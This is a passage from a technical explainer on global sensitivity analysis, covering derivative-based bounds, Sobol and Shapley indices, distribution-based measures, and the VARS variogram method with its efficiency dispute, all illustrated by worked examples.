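A large bound may be uninformative. Kucherenko and Iooss calculate the bound for a standard test function, the product of eight V-shaped functions, one for each feature. The bound is almost five times the true index for every feature. For the most important feature it is 3.83, which is useless because no index can exceed 1. For the four least important it is 0.0005, compared with a true value of 0.0001, which is still small enough to justify ignoring them.

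The bound is loose because slopes can be steep without changing the output much. Adding the ripple 0.01·sin(1000·x1), which can make a gradient useless, to the running example changes the output by at most 0.01. But it raises the average squared slope for x1 from 1 to about 51 and the bound for x1 from 0.30 to about 15.5, so a ranking by squared slopes would now put x1 far ahead of x2 and x3. The ripple would hardly affect Morris's method, because over a step of 1 it can change an elementary effect by at most 0.02.

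Kucherenko and Iooss regard Morris's large steps as a weakness because the steps miss effects that occur over shorter distances. That matters when studying small input changes, but averaging out short-range variation is an advantage when studying large ones.

Expressing a feature on a different scale can also make the bound useless. Roustant and colleagues take the sum of two independent, normally distributed features with equal variances, where the bound equals each feature's total index of 0.5. Replacing each value with its percentile leaves the model's outputs and the total indices unchanged, but the average squared slope becomes infinite, and so does the bound.

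Jumps are more serious because they make the bound invalid. Suppose a bank approves every application with a score above a cut-off. The decision is either 0 or 1, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Every feature therefore gets an average squared slope of zero, even though income could determine every decision. Roustant and colleagues restrict the inequality to functions whose changes can be recovered by adding up their slopes, which excludes jumps. This allows a ReLU network's raw score but not the yes-or-no decision based on it. Morris's method does not have this restriction, because a large step can cross the cut-off.

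A gap in the input distribution causes a similar failure. If a feature is always between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, the output can be flat within each band but differ between them. The slope is then zero at every possible input, so no finite constant C makes the inequality true.

Researchers have tightened the bound by giving the slopes different weights. For a uniform feature between −1 and 1, one version multiplies the squared slope by (1 − x_i²)/2 before averaging, so slopes near the ends of the range count for less. In the running example this gives exactly 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, but for the V-shaped test function the weighted bound is still four times the true value. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends the approach to other weights and distributions, and *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*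 (2026) continues this work.

Derivatives can also separate interactions from curved responses, which Morris's spread cannot do. The analyst measures how the slope for one feature changes as another feature moves, then averages the square of that:

ν_ij = E[ (∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j)² ]

In the running example, this is 9 for x2 and x3 and zero for both pairs that include x1. A similar inequality bounds the share of variance due to each pair's interaction. The bound for x2 and x3 is 1.11, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1, but the zeros prove that x1 doesn't interact with x2 or x3.

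### Steep slopes in machine-learning models

An average can hide a feature that matters only in a small region. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, therefore summarise the whole distribution of slopes in a curve for each feature. They calculate the slopes at the N cases in a dataset and combine them as

m(α) = [ (1/N)·Σ |∂f/∂x_i|^α ]^(1/α)

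for values of α from 1 upwards. At α = 1 this is the mean absolute slope, and at α = 2 it is the square root of ν. As α increases, the steepest slopes count for more, until at infinity only the steepest one is left. For x1 in the running example the curve is flat at 1. For x2 and x3 it rises from 1.5 to 1.73 at α = 2 and approaches 3.

A flat curve means the output responds to the feature at a constant rate, and a curve that stays near zero means the model hardly responds to the feature at any of the cases. A curve that starts low then rises steeply points to a region where the feature has an unusually strong effect. Pizarroso and colleagues concede that the curve cannot show whether this effect comes from an interaction or a curved response. They apply the method to networks with one hidden layer, including one trained on Californian house prices. They take the slopes at real cases, so they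 do not need to make up homes that could not exist.

Their main demonstration uses 50,000 simulated cases and the formula

Y = X1² + 2·X2 + 0.1·∛X3

SHAP and a method that shuffles each feature's values both gave X3 little importance. The curve for X3 rose sharply once α passed 4, because the cube root is extremely steep near zero. Pizarroso and colleagues regard this as local importance that the other methods missed.

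For large changes, the other methods gave the better answer. The slope for X3 is greater than the slope for X2 only when X3 is within about 0.002 of zero, and crossing that interval changes the output by less than 0.03. Moving X3 from −1 to 1 changes the output by 0.2, while the same move in X2 changes it by 4. Because the slope for X3 has no upper limit near zero, the steepest slope in the data also depends on how close to zero a sampled case falls. A steep curve is therefore a good reason to run the model on both sides of the steep region, but it is not evidence that the feature can change the output much.

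## Dividing output variance among inputs

In the last example, the cube-root feature X3 had by far the steepest slopes but could hardly change the output. Variance-based methods avoid this problem by measuring how much of the output's variance each feature causes. If the three features in that formula were independent and uniform from −1 to 1, X3 would cause 0.4% of the variance. These methods don't need slopes, so they also work on yes-or-no decisions, where averaged derivatives fail.

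### Splitting a function into parts

Suppose that the features are independent. Any function with a finite variance then splits into a constant, a part for each single feature, a part for each pair, and so on:

f = f_0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

The constant is the average output. The part for x_i is how far the average output moves from that constant when x_i has a known value. The part for a pair is whatever the pair adds beyond its two single parts:

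f_0 = E[f]

f_i = E[f | x_i] − f_0

f_ij = E[f | x_i, x_j] − f_i − f_j − f_0

In the running example, the average output is 0. Knowing x1 changes the average to x1, so f_1 = x1. Knowing only x2 leaves the average at 0 because x3 still varies evenly around zero, so f_2 = 0. Likewise, f_3 = 0. Knowing both x2 and x3 changes the average to 3·x2·x3, so f_23 = 3·x2·x3. The other parts are zero.

Every part averages to zero over any one of its own features. Two different parts always have at least one feature that belongs to only one of them, so averaging their product over that feature gives zero. The parts are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the output:

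V = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + …

In the running example, x1 has variance 1/3 and 3·x2·x3 has variance 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, so V = 4/3. A quarter of the variance comes from x1 alone and three quarters from the interaction between x2 and x3.

A function of 20 features has more than a million parts, so analysts usually report two numbers per feature, the Sobol indices. The *first-order index* is the share of variance due to the feature alone. The total index, which Homma and Saltelli introduced in 1996, adds the feature's interactions:

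S_i = Var( E[f | x_i] ) / V

T_i = E[ Var(f | all features except x_i) ] / V

The running example has first-order indices (0.25, 0, 0) and total indices (0.25, 0.75, 0.75). First-order indices add up to at most 1, and any shortfall from 1 is due to interactions.

The first-order index is also the fraction of the variance that learning the feature's true value would remove on average. Learning that x2 is 0 would cut the variance from 4/3 to 1/3, but learning that it is 1 would raise it to 10/3. These changes average to zero over the whole range of x2, so its first-order index is zero. The total index is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, after learning the true values of all the other features.

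A large first-order index therefore shows that a feature is important, and a small total index shows that it is unimportant, as Owen and Prieur (2016) point out in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. A small first-order index does not show that a feature is unimportant, so a regulator who used it to decide which features to ignore would wrongly discard x2 and x3.

### Two matrices and swapped columns

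The definitions suggest a slow calculation. To find S_i, an analyst could fix x_i at 1,000 different values and average 1,000 runs at each, which takes a million runs per feature. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, describe the usual shortcut. With d features:

1. Draw two independent tables of inputs, A and B, each with N rows and a column for every feature.
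2. For each feature i, make a copy of A and replace column i with the same column of B. Call this table A_i.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the d mixed tables.

The method uses d + 2 tables of N rows each, so it takes N(d + 2) runs. With N = 1,000 and d = 12 features, that is 14,000 runs, the same as the estimate for building simulations in the previous section.

Jansen's formulas then compare outputs row by row:

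T_i ≈ Σ [ f(A) − f(A_i) ]² / (2N·V)

S_i ≈ 1 − Σ [ f(B) − f(A_i) ]² / (2N·V)

Matching rows of A and A_i differ only in feature i. With the other features held fixed, their outputs are two independent draws from the same distribution. Half the average squared difference between two such draws is the variance. Averaging over all rows gives the variance that remains when only x_i is unknown, which is the numerator of T_i. Matching rows of B and A_i share only feature i, so half the average squared difference between their outputs is the variance that remains when only x_i is known. Subtracting its share of the total variance from 1 gives S_i.

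For example, suppose the first row of A is (0.5, 0.4, −0.2) and the first row of B is (−0.3, −0.6, 0.8). The running example returns 0.26 for this row of A. Swapping in the first, second and third values from B one at a time changes the output to −0.54, 0.86 and 1.46. Half the squared differences are 0.32, 0.18 and 0.72. Over many rows, the averages of these values approach 1/3, 1 and 1, and dividing them by V = 4/3 gives the total indices. With 1,000 random rows, the estimate for x2 has a standard error of about 0.04 if V is known, so it typically falls between 0.71 and 0.79.

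An analyst who wants only total indices can skip the runs on B, which reduces the cost to N(d + 1).

### Which formula to use

Several other formulas estimate the same total index. Earlier comparisons usually tested them on a few standard functions, so which formula did best could depend on the functions chosen. Puy and colleagues instead generated random functions with 3 to 100 features by combining ten kinds of one-feature response, such as jumps, waves and straight lines, and adding random interactions between pairs and triples. They also randomised the input distributions, the sampling method and the number of runs, which was at most about 1,000.

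They compared eight formulas by how well the estimated ranking of the features matched the true one:

| Formula | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Jansen; Razavi and Gupta; Janon and Monod; Azzini and Rosati | about 0.9 |
| Glen and Isaacs; Homma and Saltelli; Saltelli | about 0.35 |
| Pseudo-Owen | about 0.2 |

The difference was already large with 2 to 20 runs per feature. The three best formulas ranked features almost perfectly with 40 to 60 runs per feature. Almost all the formulas ranked features reasonably well when there were ten or fewer, but the weaker ones got worse with more. The Saltelli formula was erratic even with few features, and most of its worst reversals of the true ranking occurred with fewer than ten.

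The weaker formulas often produced impossible values. Some simulations gave negative indices for a quarter to three quarters of the features, and two of the formulas also gave many indices above 1. Jansen's formula sums squares, so it cannot produce a negative index. The Razavi and Gupta formula ranked features well but overestimated the indices in small samples, so it is a poor choice for someone who needs the actual shares of variance.

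The design may have favoured Jansen's formula, because the random functions had no known exact answers and Puy and colleagues used it with 2,048 rows to compute the "true" indices. This is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0.9 against 0.35, particularly since three other formulas did about as well as Jansen's. Even the best formulas were less accurate when the input distributions were strongly skewed.

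### What goes wrong when features are dependent

Everything so far has assumed independent features, and real features rarely are. Take the homes from earlier, whose floor area and number of rooms each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that a price model simply adds the two, so it has no interaction. Knowing the floor area now also changes the expected number of rooms, so the recipe for the parts gives

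f_area = 1.8·area

f_rooms = 1.8·rooms

f_both = −0.8·(area + rooms)

The last part only corrects for counting the correlation twice, although it looks like an interaction. The parts are also correlated with each other, so their variances add up to 8.78, while the variance of the price is 3.6.

The two indices can still be computed, but their meanings change. Each feature has a first-order index of 0.9 and a total index of 0.1, so the total is smaller than the first-order part it should include. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) shows for the same function that both total indices would be zero if the correlation were perfect. Either feature alone would then determine the price, so the other would add no information. An analyst who fixed every feature with a small total index would fix both and remove all variation in the price.

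Swapping columns also fails, because it pairs the floor area of one home with the number of rooms in another and so again produces thirty-square-metre homes with twenty rooms. Jansen's formula would give each feature a total index of 0.28, whereas the correct value is 0.1 and independent features would have 0.5. Owen and Prieur describe a case in which swapping is impossible. If the only inputs that occur are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), then x2 cannot change when x1 is 1. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) notes that the most widely used estimators cannot process dependent data, and lists newer ones that work directly from a table of existing inputs and outputs.

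One repair keeps the decomposition but requires each part to be uncorrelated only with the parts for subsets of its own features. Owen and Prieur give two objections to the importance measures built on this version. The theory requires that no combination of individually possible values be too rare, which rules out even correlated normal distributions. A feature can also receive a negative importance and so rank below one that the model ignores. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that a decomposition exists under milder conditions, one of which is that no group of features exactly determines another. According to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), there is no closed formula for the decomposition when features are dependent, but the TreeHFD algorithm can estimate the parts from data using ensembles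 of decision trees.

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, describe another approach, which gives each feature four indices. The "full" first-order and total indices include what a feature contributes through its correlation with others, and the "independent" ones exclude it. If both total indices are zero, the analyst can drop the feature. The four indices are more informative than a single score, but they don't divide the variance into shares that add up to 1.

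### Shapley effects

The Shapley formula that divides a single prediction can also divide variance. The value of a set of features becomes the variance that knowing them would explain:

v(S) = Var( E[f | x_S] )

Each feature's share is the average amount it adds over all orders in which the features can join, divided by V. Art Owen proposed this in 2014, and *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* named the shares *Shapley effects* and applied them to dependent features.

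In the running example, x1 always adds 1/3 to the explained variance. x2 adds 1 if it joins after x3 and nothing otherwise, so it adds 0.5 on average, as does x3. Dividing these averages by the total variance of 4/3 gives Shapley effects of (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). When features are independent, the formula divides each interaction equally among its members, so each Shapley effect lies between the feature's first-order and total indices.

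Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1 even when features are dependent. For the price model that adds area and rooms, each feature gets 0.5 regardless of their correlation. Owen and Prieur also prove that re-expressing a feature on another scale does not change the effects, and that two features that determine each other exactly get equal shares.

The main objection to Shapley effects is that they can attribute output variance to features the model does not use. If the price model returns the floor area alone, the number of rooms still gets a Shapley effect of half the squared correlation, or 0.32, because rooms help to predict area. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) discusses this behaviour, nicknamed "Shapley's joke". A feature with a tiny role in the model can also get a large Shapley effect. In Cho and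 Joseph's example, the function x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3, x3 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1 and a Shapley effect of 0.20.

If ten features carry identical information, each gets a tenth of the credit, so adding redundant columns to a dataset makes an important feature look minor. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) adds that Shapley effects cannot distinguish interaction between inputs from dependence between them, so a share of 0.375, for example, could come from either.

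Herin and colleagues propose *proportional marginal effects* as a remedy. These also average over orders of joining, but they give the orders unequal weights, based on the total indices of groups of features. A feature whose total index is zero gets nothing. In the example with 0.001·x3, the share of x3 falls from 0.20 to 0.0000005. For the running example the result is (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), the same as the Shapley effects. The two price models show how the measures differ when features are correlated:

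| Price model | Feature | First-order | Total | Shapley effect | Proportional marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| area + rooms | area | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| area + rooms | rooms | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| area only | area | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| area only | rooms | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Whether the 0.32 for rooms is a mistake depends on the purpose, as it did with conditional filling in SHAP. A share like this would mislead an auditor checking whether a model uses race. A regulator who wants to know how much scores differ between racial groups, whatever the cause, can use the first-order index of race. This index is simpler than either kind of share and still measures that difference when features are correlated.

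Proportional marginal effects assume a model that always returns the same output for the same input. Cho and Joseph adapt them to noisy data by first selecting the features that help predict the output, then dividing the variance among only those features. Using fewer features also reduces the computation, because both kinds of share involve every possible set of features.

Several algorithms reduce the computation needed for Shapley effects. In *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo reduce the computational burden from d!·d to 2^d, or from 36 million to 1,024 for ten features. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) samples random orders of the features instead of listing every set of them, and needs N(d + 1) model runs. It also works with dependent features if the analyst can draw some of the features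 from their distribution given the others, which is often the hardest part. In *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues calculate exact shares for Gaussian processes built from separate single-feature and interaction parts, in time that grows only with the square of the number of features.

### Averages and clusters of local scores

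Many machine-learning practitioners instead rank features globally by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP scores over all the cases in a dataset. This ranking can differ from the one given by Shapley effects, although the two measures are easily confused.

At any point of the running example, the SHAP scores are x1 for the first feature and 1.5·x2·x3 for each of the others. Over the whole range, the averages of their absolute values are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375:

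| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total index | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shapley effect | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Average absolute SHAP score | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The average SHAP score ranks x1 first, while the Shapley effects rank it last. Averaging squares instead of absolute values would still put x1 first, by 0.33 to 0.25. SHAP halves the interaction at each point before any squaring, and the squares of the two halves add up to only half the square of the whole. Shapley effects divide the interaction's variance after squaring, so the shares add up to the full variance.

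Neither ranking is wrong. The average absolute SHAP score describes the typical size of a feature's contribution to a prediction, not its share of the variance. It is in the units of the output, which can be useful. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) warn in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* that such averages can be ad hoc, since an analyst could just as well report the largest score or the 95th percentile. They recommend comparing the result with a measure designed for the whole dataset.

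Any single global score can also fail to describe any individual case. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) constructed a dataset in which only feature A predicts the label for half the cases and only feature B for the other half. Their method, GAM, groups similar local explanations instead of averaging them. It turns each explanation into percentages, measures how differently each pair of explanations ranks the features, and then sorts the explanations into a chosen number of clusters. Each cluster gets one typical explanation and a count of the cases it covers.

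Using LIME scores for a small neural network, GAM produced one group of 953 cases in which A had 93% of the importance and another of 1,047 in which B had 95%. A weighted average of the two groups would have given A 47% and B 53%, which doesn't match any case in the data. When A was the predictive feature in 75% of cases, GAM put 72% of them in A's group.

Clustering local scores shows how many kinds of explanation a model needs, which variance shares can't show. But any fault in the local scores carries over to the clusters. For example, if LIME misses an interaction in every case, the clusters will miss it too. GAM also discards the signs of the scores, so it would group applicants whose income helped them with applicants whose income hurt them.

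### Keeping the local scores visible

Borgonovo and colleagues propose a combined approach that they call "glocal". They start from a Shapley value for a single case, in which the value of a set of features is the squared distance that knowing them moves the expected output from its average:

v(S) = ( E[f | x_S] − E[f] )²

Averaging these scores over all cases and dividing by V gives the Shapley effects. An analyst can therefore plot the individual scores to see where in the data each feature's importance comes from. In the running example, the scores are (1, 0, 0) at the point (1, 0, 0) and (3, 6.5, 6.5) at (1, 1, 1), so the interaction matters near the corners and disappears when x2 and x3 are zero.

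They applied this to the health insurance premiums of 986 people, using a small neural network with ten features such as age, weight, chronic disease and organ transplants. The network explained 80% of the variance in premiums it had not been trained on. Age had the largest Shapley effect overall, but among people aged 30 to 40, having had a transplant had the largest. This is probably partly because people in that group differ little in age. The group's result is still more useful than the overall one to an insurer or customer who wants to know why premiums differ within the group.

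The squared scores have no sign, so Borgonovo and colleagues also compared each person with an average policyholder using ordinary signed Shapley values. Age lowered the premium for people under 30 and raised it for those over 50. A third calculation compared the cheapest and most expensive policies at each age. For people over 50, weight was the second most important reason for the difference, and a policyholder might be able to act on that information.

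The method also extends to pairs of features, such as age and the number of major surgeries. Being over 50 and having had at least two surgeries raised the predicted premium by more than the sum of their separate effects. Yet the pair had a strongly negative joint score for explained variance, meaning that the two features largely carry the same information. Two features can therefore interact in the model and also be redundant in the data, and a single importance score would show neither.

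### What variance leaves out

The shares describe a function together with an input distribution, and moving the distribution can change even the kind of effect they report. Suppose that x2 and x3 in the running example range from 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. Their ranges are as wide as before, but these are the new indices:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
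| Total index | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The interaction's share of the variance falls from 75% to 14%, although the function is the same. When x3 is never negative, raising x2 never lowers the output, so x2 now has an effect of its own. A statement like "this model is mostly interactions" is therefore incomplete without the input distribution.

The indices also do not show the direction of a feature's effect. Reversing the sign of the whole function leaves every index unchanged, so a regulator could learn that income causes 40% of the variance in credit scores without learning whether higher incomes raise them. Plotting the part f_i for each important feature shows the direction when the feature has an effect of its own.

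Variance is only one way to measure importance. Because it squares deviations, a feature that raises the output by 10 in 1% of cases contributes about as much variance as one that moves it up or down by 1 in every case. Someone insuring against disasters may care far more about the first feature, while someone setting everyday prices may care far more about the second.

Distribution-based indices compare the whole distribution of outputs instead. The best known is the *delta index*:

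δ_i = ½ · E[ ∫ | p(y) − p(y | x_i) | dy ]

Here p(y) is the probability density of the output and p(y | x_i) is its density once x_i is known. The integral is the area between the two curves. Half of that area is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one curve into the other, and δ_i is the average of this share over the values of x_i. The index is 0 if knowing x_i never changes the output's distribution, and it cannot exceed 1.

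In the running example, x2 has a first-order index of zero because knowing x2 never changes the average output, but it does change the spread. The output is uniform between −1 and 1 when x2 is 0, but falls outside this range 36% of the time when x2 is unknown. Learning that x2 is 0 therefore moves 36% of the probability into this range, so the delta index for x2 is above zero.

The definition of the delta index does not require independent features, and Iooss and Prieur mention an application to a gas transmission model whose inputs are dependent. An unused feature can score above zero if it is correlated with a used one, as the number of rooms would in the price model that uses only area. The delta index has no sign either. To compute it, an analyst has to estimate entire distributions from the model's outputs, which is harder than estimating a variance.

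## How the ranking of inputs depends on the size of the change

Averaged squared slopes measure the effect of very small steps. Sobol indices measure the effect of replacing a feature's value with another random one, which is usually a large step. Peter's adviser is asking about a raise of 10,000 a year, which is probably in between. If the ranking of features differs between small and large steps, neither measure is guaranteed to give the right ranking for that raise.

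### The directional variogram

The *directional variogram*, a tool from spatial statistics, measures a feature's effect at a chosen perturbation scale. It is half the mean squared change in the output when one feature moves by h and the others stay fixed:

γ_i(h) = ½ · E[ ( f(x with x_i raised by h) − f(x) )² ]

The average covers every starting point from which the step stays within the feature's range. The other features take all their possible values across these starting points, so the average also includes the effects of interactions.

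In the running example, the variogram is 0.5h² for x1 and 1.5h² for each of x2 and x3. The last two score three times as high as x1 at every step size, so scale makes no difference to the ranking. It does in this second function, whose two features are also independent and uniform from −1 to 1:

g = x1 + 0.2·sin(10π·x2)

The output rises steadily with x1. The feature x2 adds a wave that repeats every 0.2 and never moves the output more than 0.2 from the middle. The variograms are

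γ_1(h) = 0.5h²

γ_2(h) ≈ 0.04·sin²(5πh)

For small h, the second is about 9.9h², nearly 20 times the first. But it can't exceed 0.04, while the first keeps growing:

| Step h | Variogram of x1 | Variogram of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00098 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

x2 ranks first for steps up to about 0.16, and x1 ranks first for all larger ones. A step of exactly 0.2 or 1 in x2 has no effect at all, because it covers a whole number of waves and the output returns to the same height.

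### From slopes to variance

A very small step changes the output of a smooth function by about h times the slope. The variogram is then

γ_i(h) ≈ ½ · h² · ν_i

where ν_i is the mean squared slope. For g, the mean squared slopes are 1 and 19.7, so a derivative-based analysis puts x2 far ahead. A variance-based analysis does the opposite. The variance is 1/3 from x1 and 0.02 from x2, which gives x1 94% of the total.

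Jansen's formula for the total index shows why variance favours large steps. It works like the variogram, except that the two values of the feature are independent random draws instead of a fixed distance apart. The total index is therefore an average of the variogram over all distances:

T_i = (1/V) · ∫ γ_i(h)·p(h) dh

Here p(h) is the probability density of the distance between two random draws. For a uniform feature, that distance averages a third of the range. In g the average distance is 0.67, well above the distance at which x1 becomes the top-ranked input.

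Razavi and Gupta (2016), in *A New Framework for Comprehensive, Robust, and Efficient Global Sensitivity Analysis*, built a general method on the variogram. They called it *VARS*, for Variogram Analysis of Response Surfaces, and proved that the Morris and Sobol measures are special cases of it. VARS gets the total index by adding C_i(h), the covariance between outputs that are h apart along feature i:

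T_i = ( E[γ_i(h)] + E[C_i(h)] ) / V

The averages are over the values of the other features. For x2 in g, the variogram is 0.02 − 0.02·cos(10πh) and the covariance is 0.02·cos(10πh). Their sum is 0.02 at every h, and dividing it by the total variance of 0.353 gives the correct index of 0.057. This version of the total index, called VARS-TO, is the Razavi and Gupta formula from the earlier comparison of eight estimators.

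VARS also summarises the scales in between by integrating the variogram from zero up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the feature's range. The results are called IVARS10, IVARS30 and IVARS50. For g, they trace the change from one ranking to the other:

| Measure | x1 | x2 | x1 as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared slope | 1 | 19.7 | 5% |
| IVARS10 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 | 25% |
| IVARS30 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 75% |
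| IVARS50 | 0.167 | 0.020 | 89% |
| Variance | 0.333 | 0.020 | 94% |

### What happens in environmental models

In *Insights into sensitivity analysis of Earth and environmental systems models*, Haghnegahdar and Razavi (2017) used VARS to study the effect of perturbation scale in real simulators, including MESH, which combines land-surface processes with hydrology, and two hydrological models, the Soil and Water Assessment Tool (SWAT) and HydroGeoSphere. They concluded that the choice of scale is subjective, commonly overlooked and significantly affects the results. Two analysts, one using a derivative-based method and the other a variance-based one, could therefore disagree about which parameters matter in the same simulator without either making a mistake.

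Whether Morris's method is small-scale, as they class it, depends on its step size. On the usual four-level grid, a step covers two thirds of the range, which is twice the average distance between two random draws. Applied to g, this grid gives x1 an elementary effect of 1 and x2 an effect of −0.13 from every starting point. Morris's method would therefore rank x1 first and make the wave look like a weak, steady downward trend.

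In *Sensitivity Analysis and Insights into Hydrological Processes and Uncertainty at Different Scales* (2015), Haghnegahdar, Razavi and colleagues applied VARS to the same three models and found that a parameter's importance could also depend on the size of the area simulated and on whether the analyst looked at high flows, low flows or the total volume of water. The size of the area, which hydrologists also call "scale", ranged from a single hillslope to a whole watershed.

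The ranking does not always change with scale. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) compares several global methods on three simulators and reports generally similar rankings. One would expect this if the important parameters in those simulators had fairly smooth effects. The ranking of g's inputs reverses because x2 has a rapid but shallow effect, and an analyst usually can't tell in advance whether a model contains such an effect.

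### How VARS samples the inputs

To estimate variograms, VARS runs the model on "stars". Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2021), in *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol’ indices?*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a random point as the centre of a star.
2. For each feature, run the model at evenly spaced values along its range, keeping the other features at the centre's values.
3. Collect all the pairs of points on each line that are one space apart, two spaces apart and so on.
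4. Repeat from other centres, and take half the mean squared difference for each distance.

If the points are spaced a fraction Δ of the range apart, N stars for k features take N·[k·(1/Δ − 1) + 1] runs. With ten features and a spacing of a tenth of the range, each star takes 91 runs. Each line has ten points, which form 45 pairs. The same runs cover nine step sizes, whereas Morris's method would need a new set of runs for each one.

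The analyst must still choose the spacing between points, and the choice can hide an effect completely. The usual spacing is a tenth of the range, which in g is 0.2, the length of one wave. Every sampled point on a line along x2 would then have the same output, so VARS would give x2 a score of zero at every scale. Halving the spacing would reveal the wave.

### Which scale makes a feature important?

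Razavi and Gupta argued that VARS matches people's intuitions about sensitivity better than Sobol indices do. One of their examples compares two functions with the same variance, one with a single peak and one with several. The functions are equally sensitive according to Sobol indices, but the one with several peaks is more sensitive according to the variogram for steps of up to 0.2.

Puy and colleagues replied that this leaves "importance" undefined. Someone deciding which uncertain input to measure first should care about how much measuring each one would reduce the output's variance, and by that standard the two functions are equal. They also asked what a policymaker should do with a parameter that is important under IVARS10 but less so under IVARS30.

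They found that by November 2020, 86 studies had cited the two papers that introduced VARS, but only 33 had applied it. Razavi or Gupta was an author of 13 of those. Among the 24 studies that gave enough detail, 15 reported a single measure, either IVARS50 or VARS-TO. Both are close to the total index, so most of these users had not looked at how sensitivity varied with scale. This only shows researchers' habits, which also keep one-at-a-time tests popular.

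The policymaker's question has an answer if the size of the expected change is known. An engineer who expects a parameter to drift by 5% of its range should look at the variogram for that step, even if another parameter causes more variance over the full range. The step can differ between features. If x1 in g usually moves by 0.5 and x2 by 0.1, the variogram values to compare are 0.125 and 0.04. If the expected changes are unknown, the analyst has no good reason to prefer one IVARS measure to another, and the total index at least has a clear meaning.

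### The dispute over efficiency

Razavi and Gupta also reported that VARS was at least one to two orders of magnitude more efficient than the Morris and Sobol methods, or roughly 10 to 100 times. Puy and colleagues traced the comparison with Sobol indices to three cases. These are the model runs each method needed for a correct ranking or, for MESH, a stable estimate:

| Model | Features | VARS-TO | Sobol total index |
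|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of six one-feature functions | 6 | 60 | over 6,000 |
| HYMOD, a rainfall and runoff model | 5 | 500 | 10,000 |
| MESH | 45 | 5,000 | over 100,000 |

In their rebuttal, Puy and colleagues mainly object that Razavi and Gupta compared VARS with the Saltelli formula, one of the least accurate ways to estimate the total index, and that the most impressive result for VARS, the factor of 100, came from a function without interactions, for which one line along each feature is enough. When Puy and colleagues used the same shortcut with the Sobol method, they got the correct ranking with 896 runs, which reduced the advantage of VARS from a factor of over 100 to about 15.

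The third objection is that Razavi and Gupta judged each method by how often it ranked the features wrongly, not by the error in its indices. When Puy and colleagues measured that error, the Sobol shortcut was up to 100 times more accurate than VARS-TO. An analyst who only needs a ranking could still reasonably choose VARS for a model without interactions, but few environmental models are known to lack them.

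For a broader test, Puy and colleagues compared VARS-TO with Jansen's formula in 4,096 simulations. Each used a randomly generated function with 3 to 50 features and many interactions. They also varied the input distributions, the number of stars (from 3 to 50) and the spacing (from 1% to 20% of the range), then measured how well each method's results correlated with the "true" indices:

| Method | Median correlation | 95% of simulations |
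|---|---|---|
| Jansen | 0.99 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| VARS-TO | 0.97 | 0.87 to 0.99 |

VARS-TO did slightly better with fewer than 50 runs per feature, while Jansen's formula did better with many features. VARS-TO performed worst when inputs were normally distributed, because its evenly spaced points extend to the ends of the range. These correspond to extreme values of a normal distribution, and a few extreme outputs can distort the estimate. Its median correlation was still 0.97 without those cases.

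Puy and colleagues again took the "true" indices from Jansen's formula, but the difference between the methods is too small to matter much. The test is good evidence against VARS having a general advantage of 20 times or more over Sobol indices, but it does not address the claim about Morris's method. VARS also still has a practical advantage, because it gives the analyst the variogram at many scales for about the same amount of computation as a total index.

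The closest thing to an answer from Razavi and Gupta is the position paper by Razavi and colleagues on the future of sensitivity analysis, which the two co-wrote with their three critics. It appeared online a month before the rebuttal. It describes variogram-based measures as more comprehensive because they combine information from a range of scales, and cites work by Puy among the evidence for their efficiency. It does not repeat the figure of 10 to 100 times or respond to the specific objections.

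### X-VARS and models that agree only on predictions

The original VARS assumes independent, uniformly distributed features, which is rarely true of the data used to train machine-learning models. The University of Saskatchewan's *Variogram Analysis of Response Surfaces (VARS)* page describes several extensions its developers have since released. G-VARS handles correlated, non-uniform features by sampling some features conditionally on the others. D-VARS estimates the strength of each relationship from an existing table of inputs and outputs, so it needs no new model runs. X-VARS is for explaining machine-learning models, including neural networks and decision trees.

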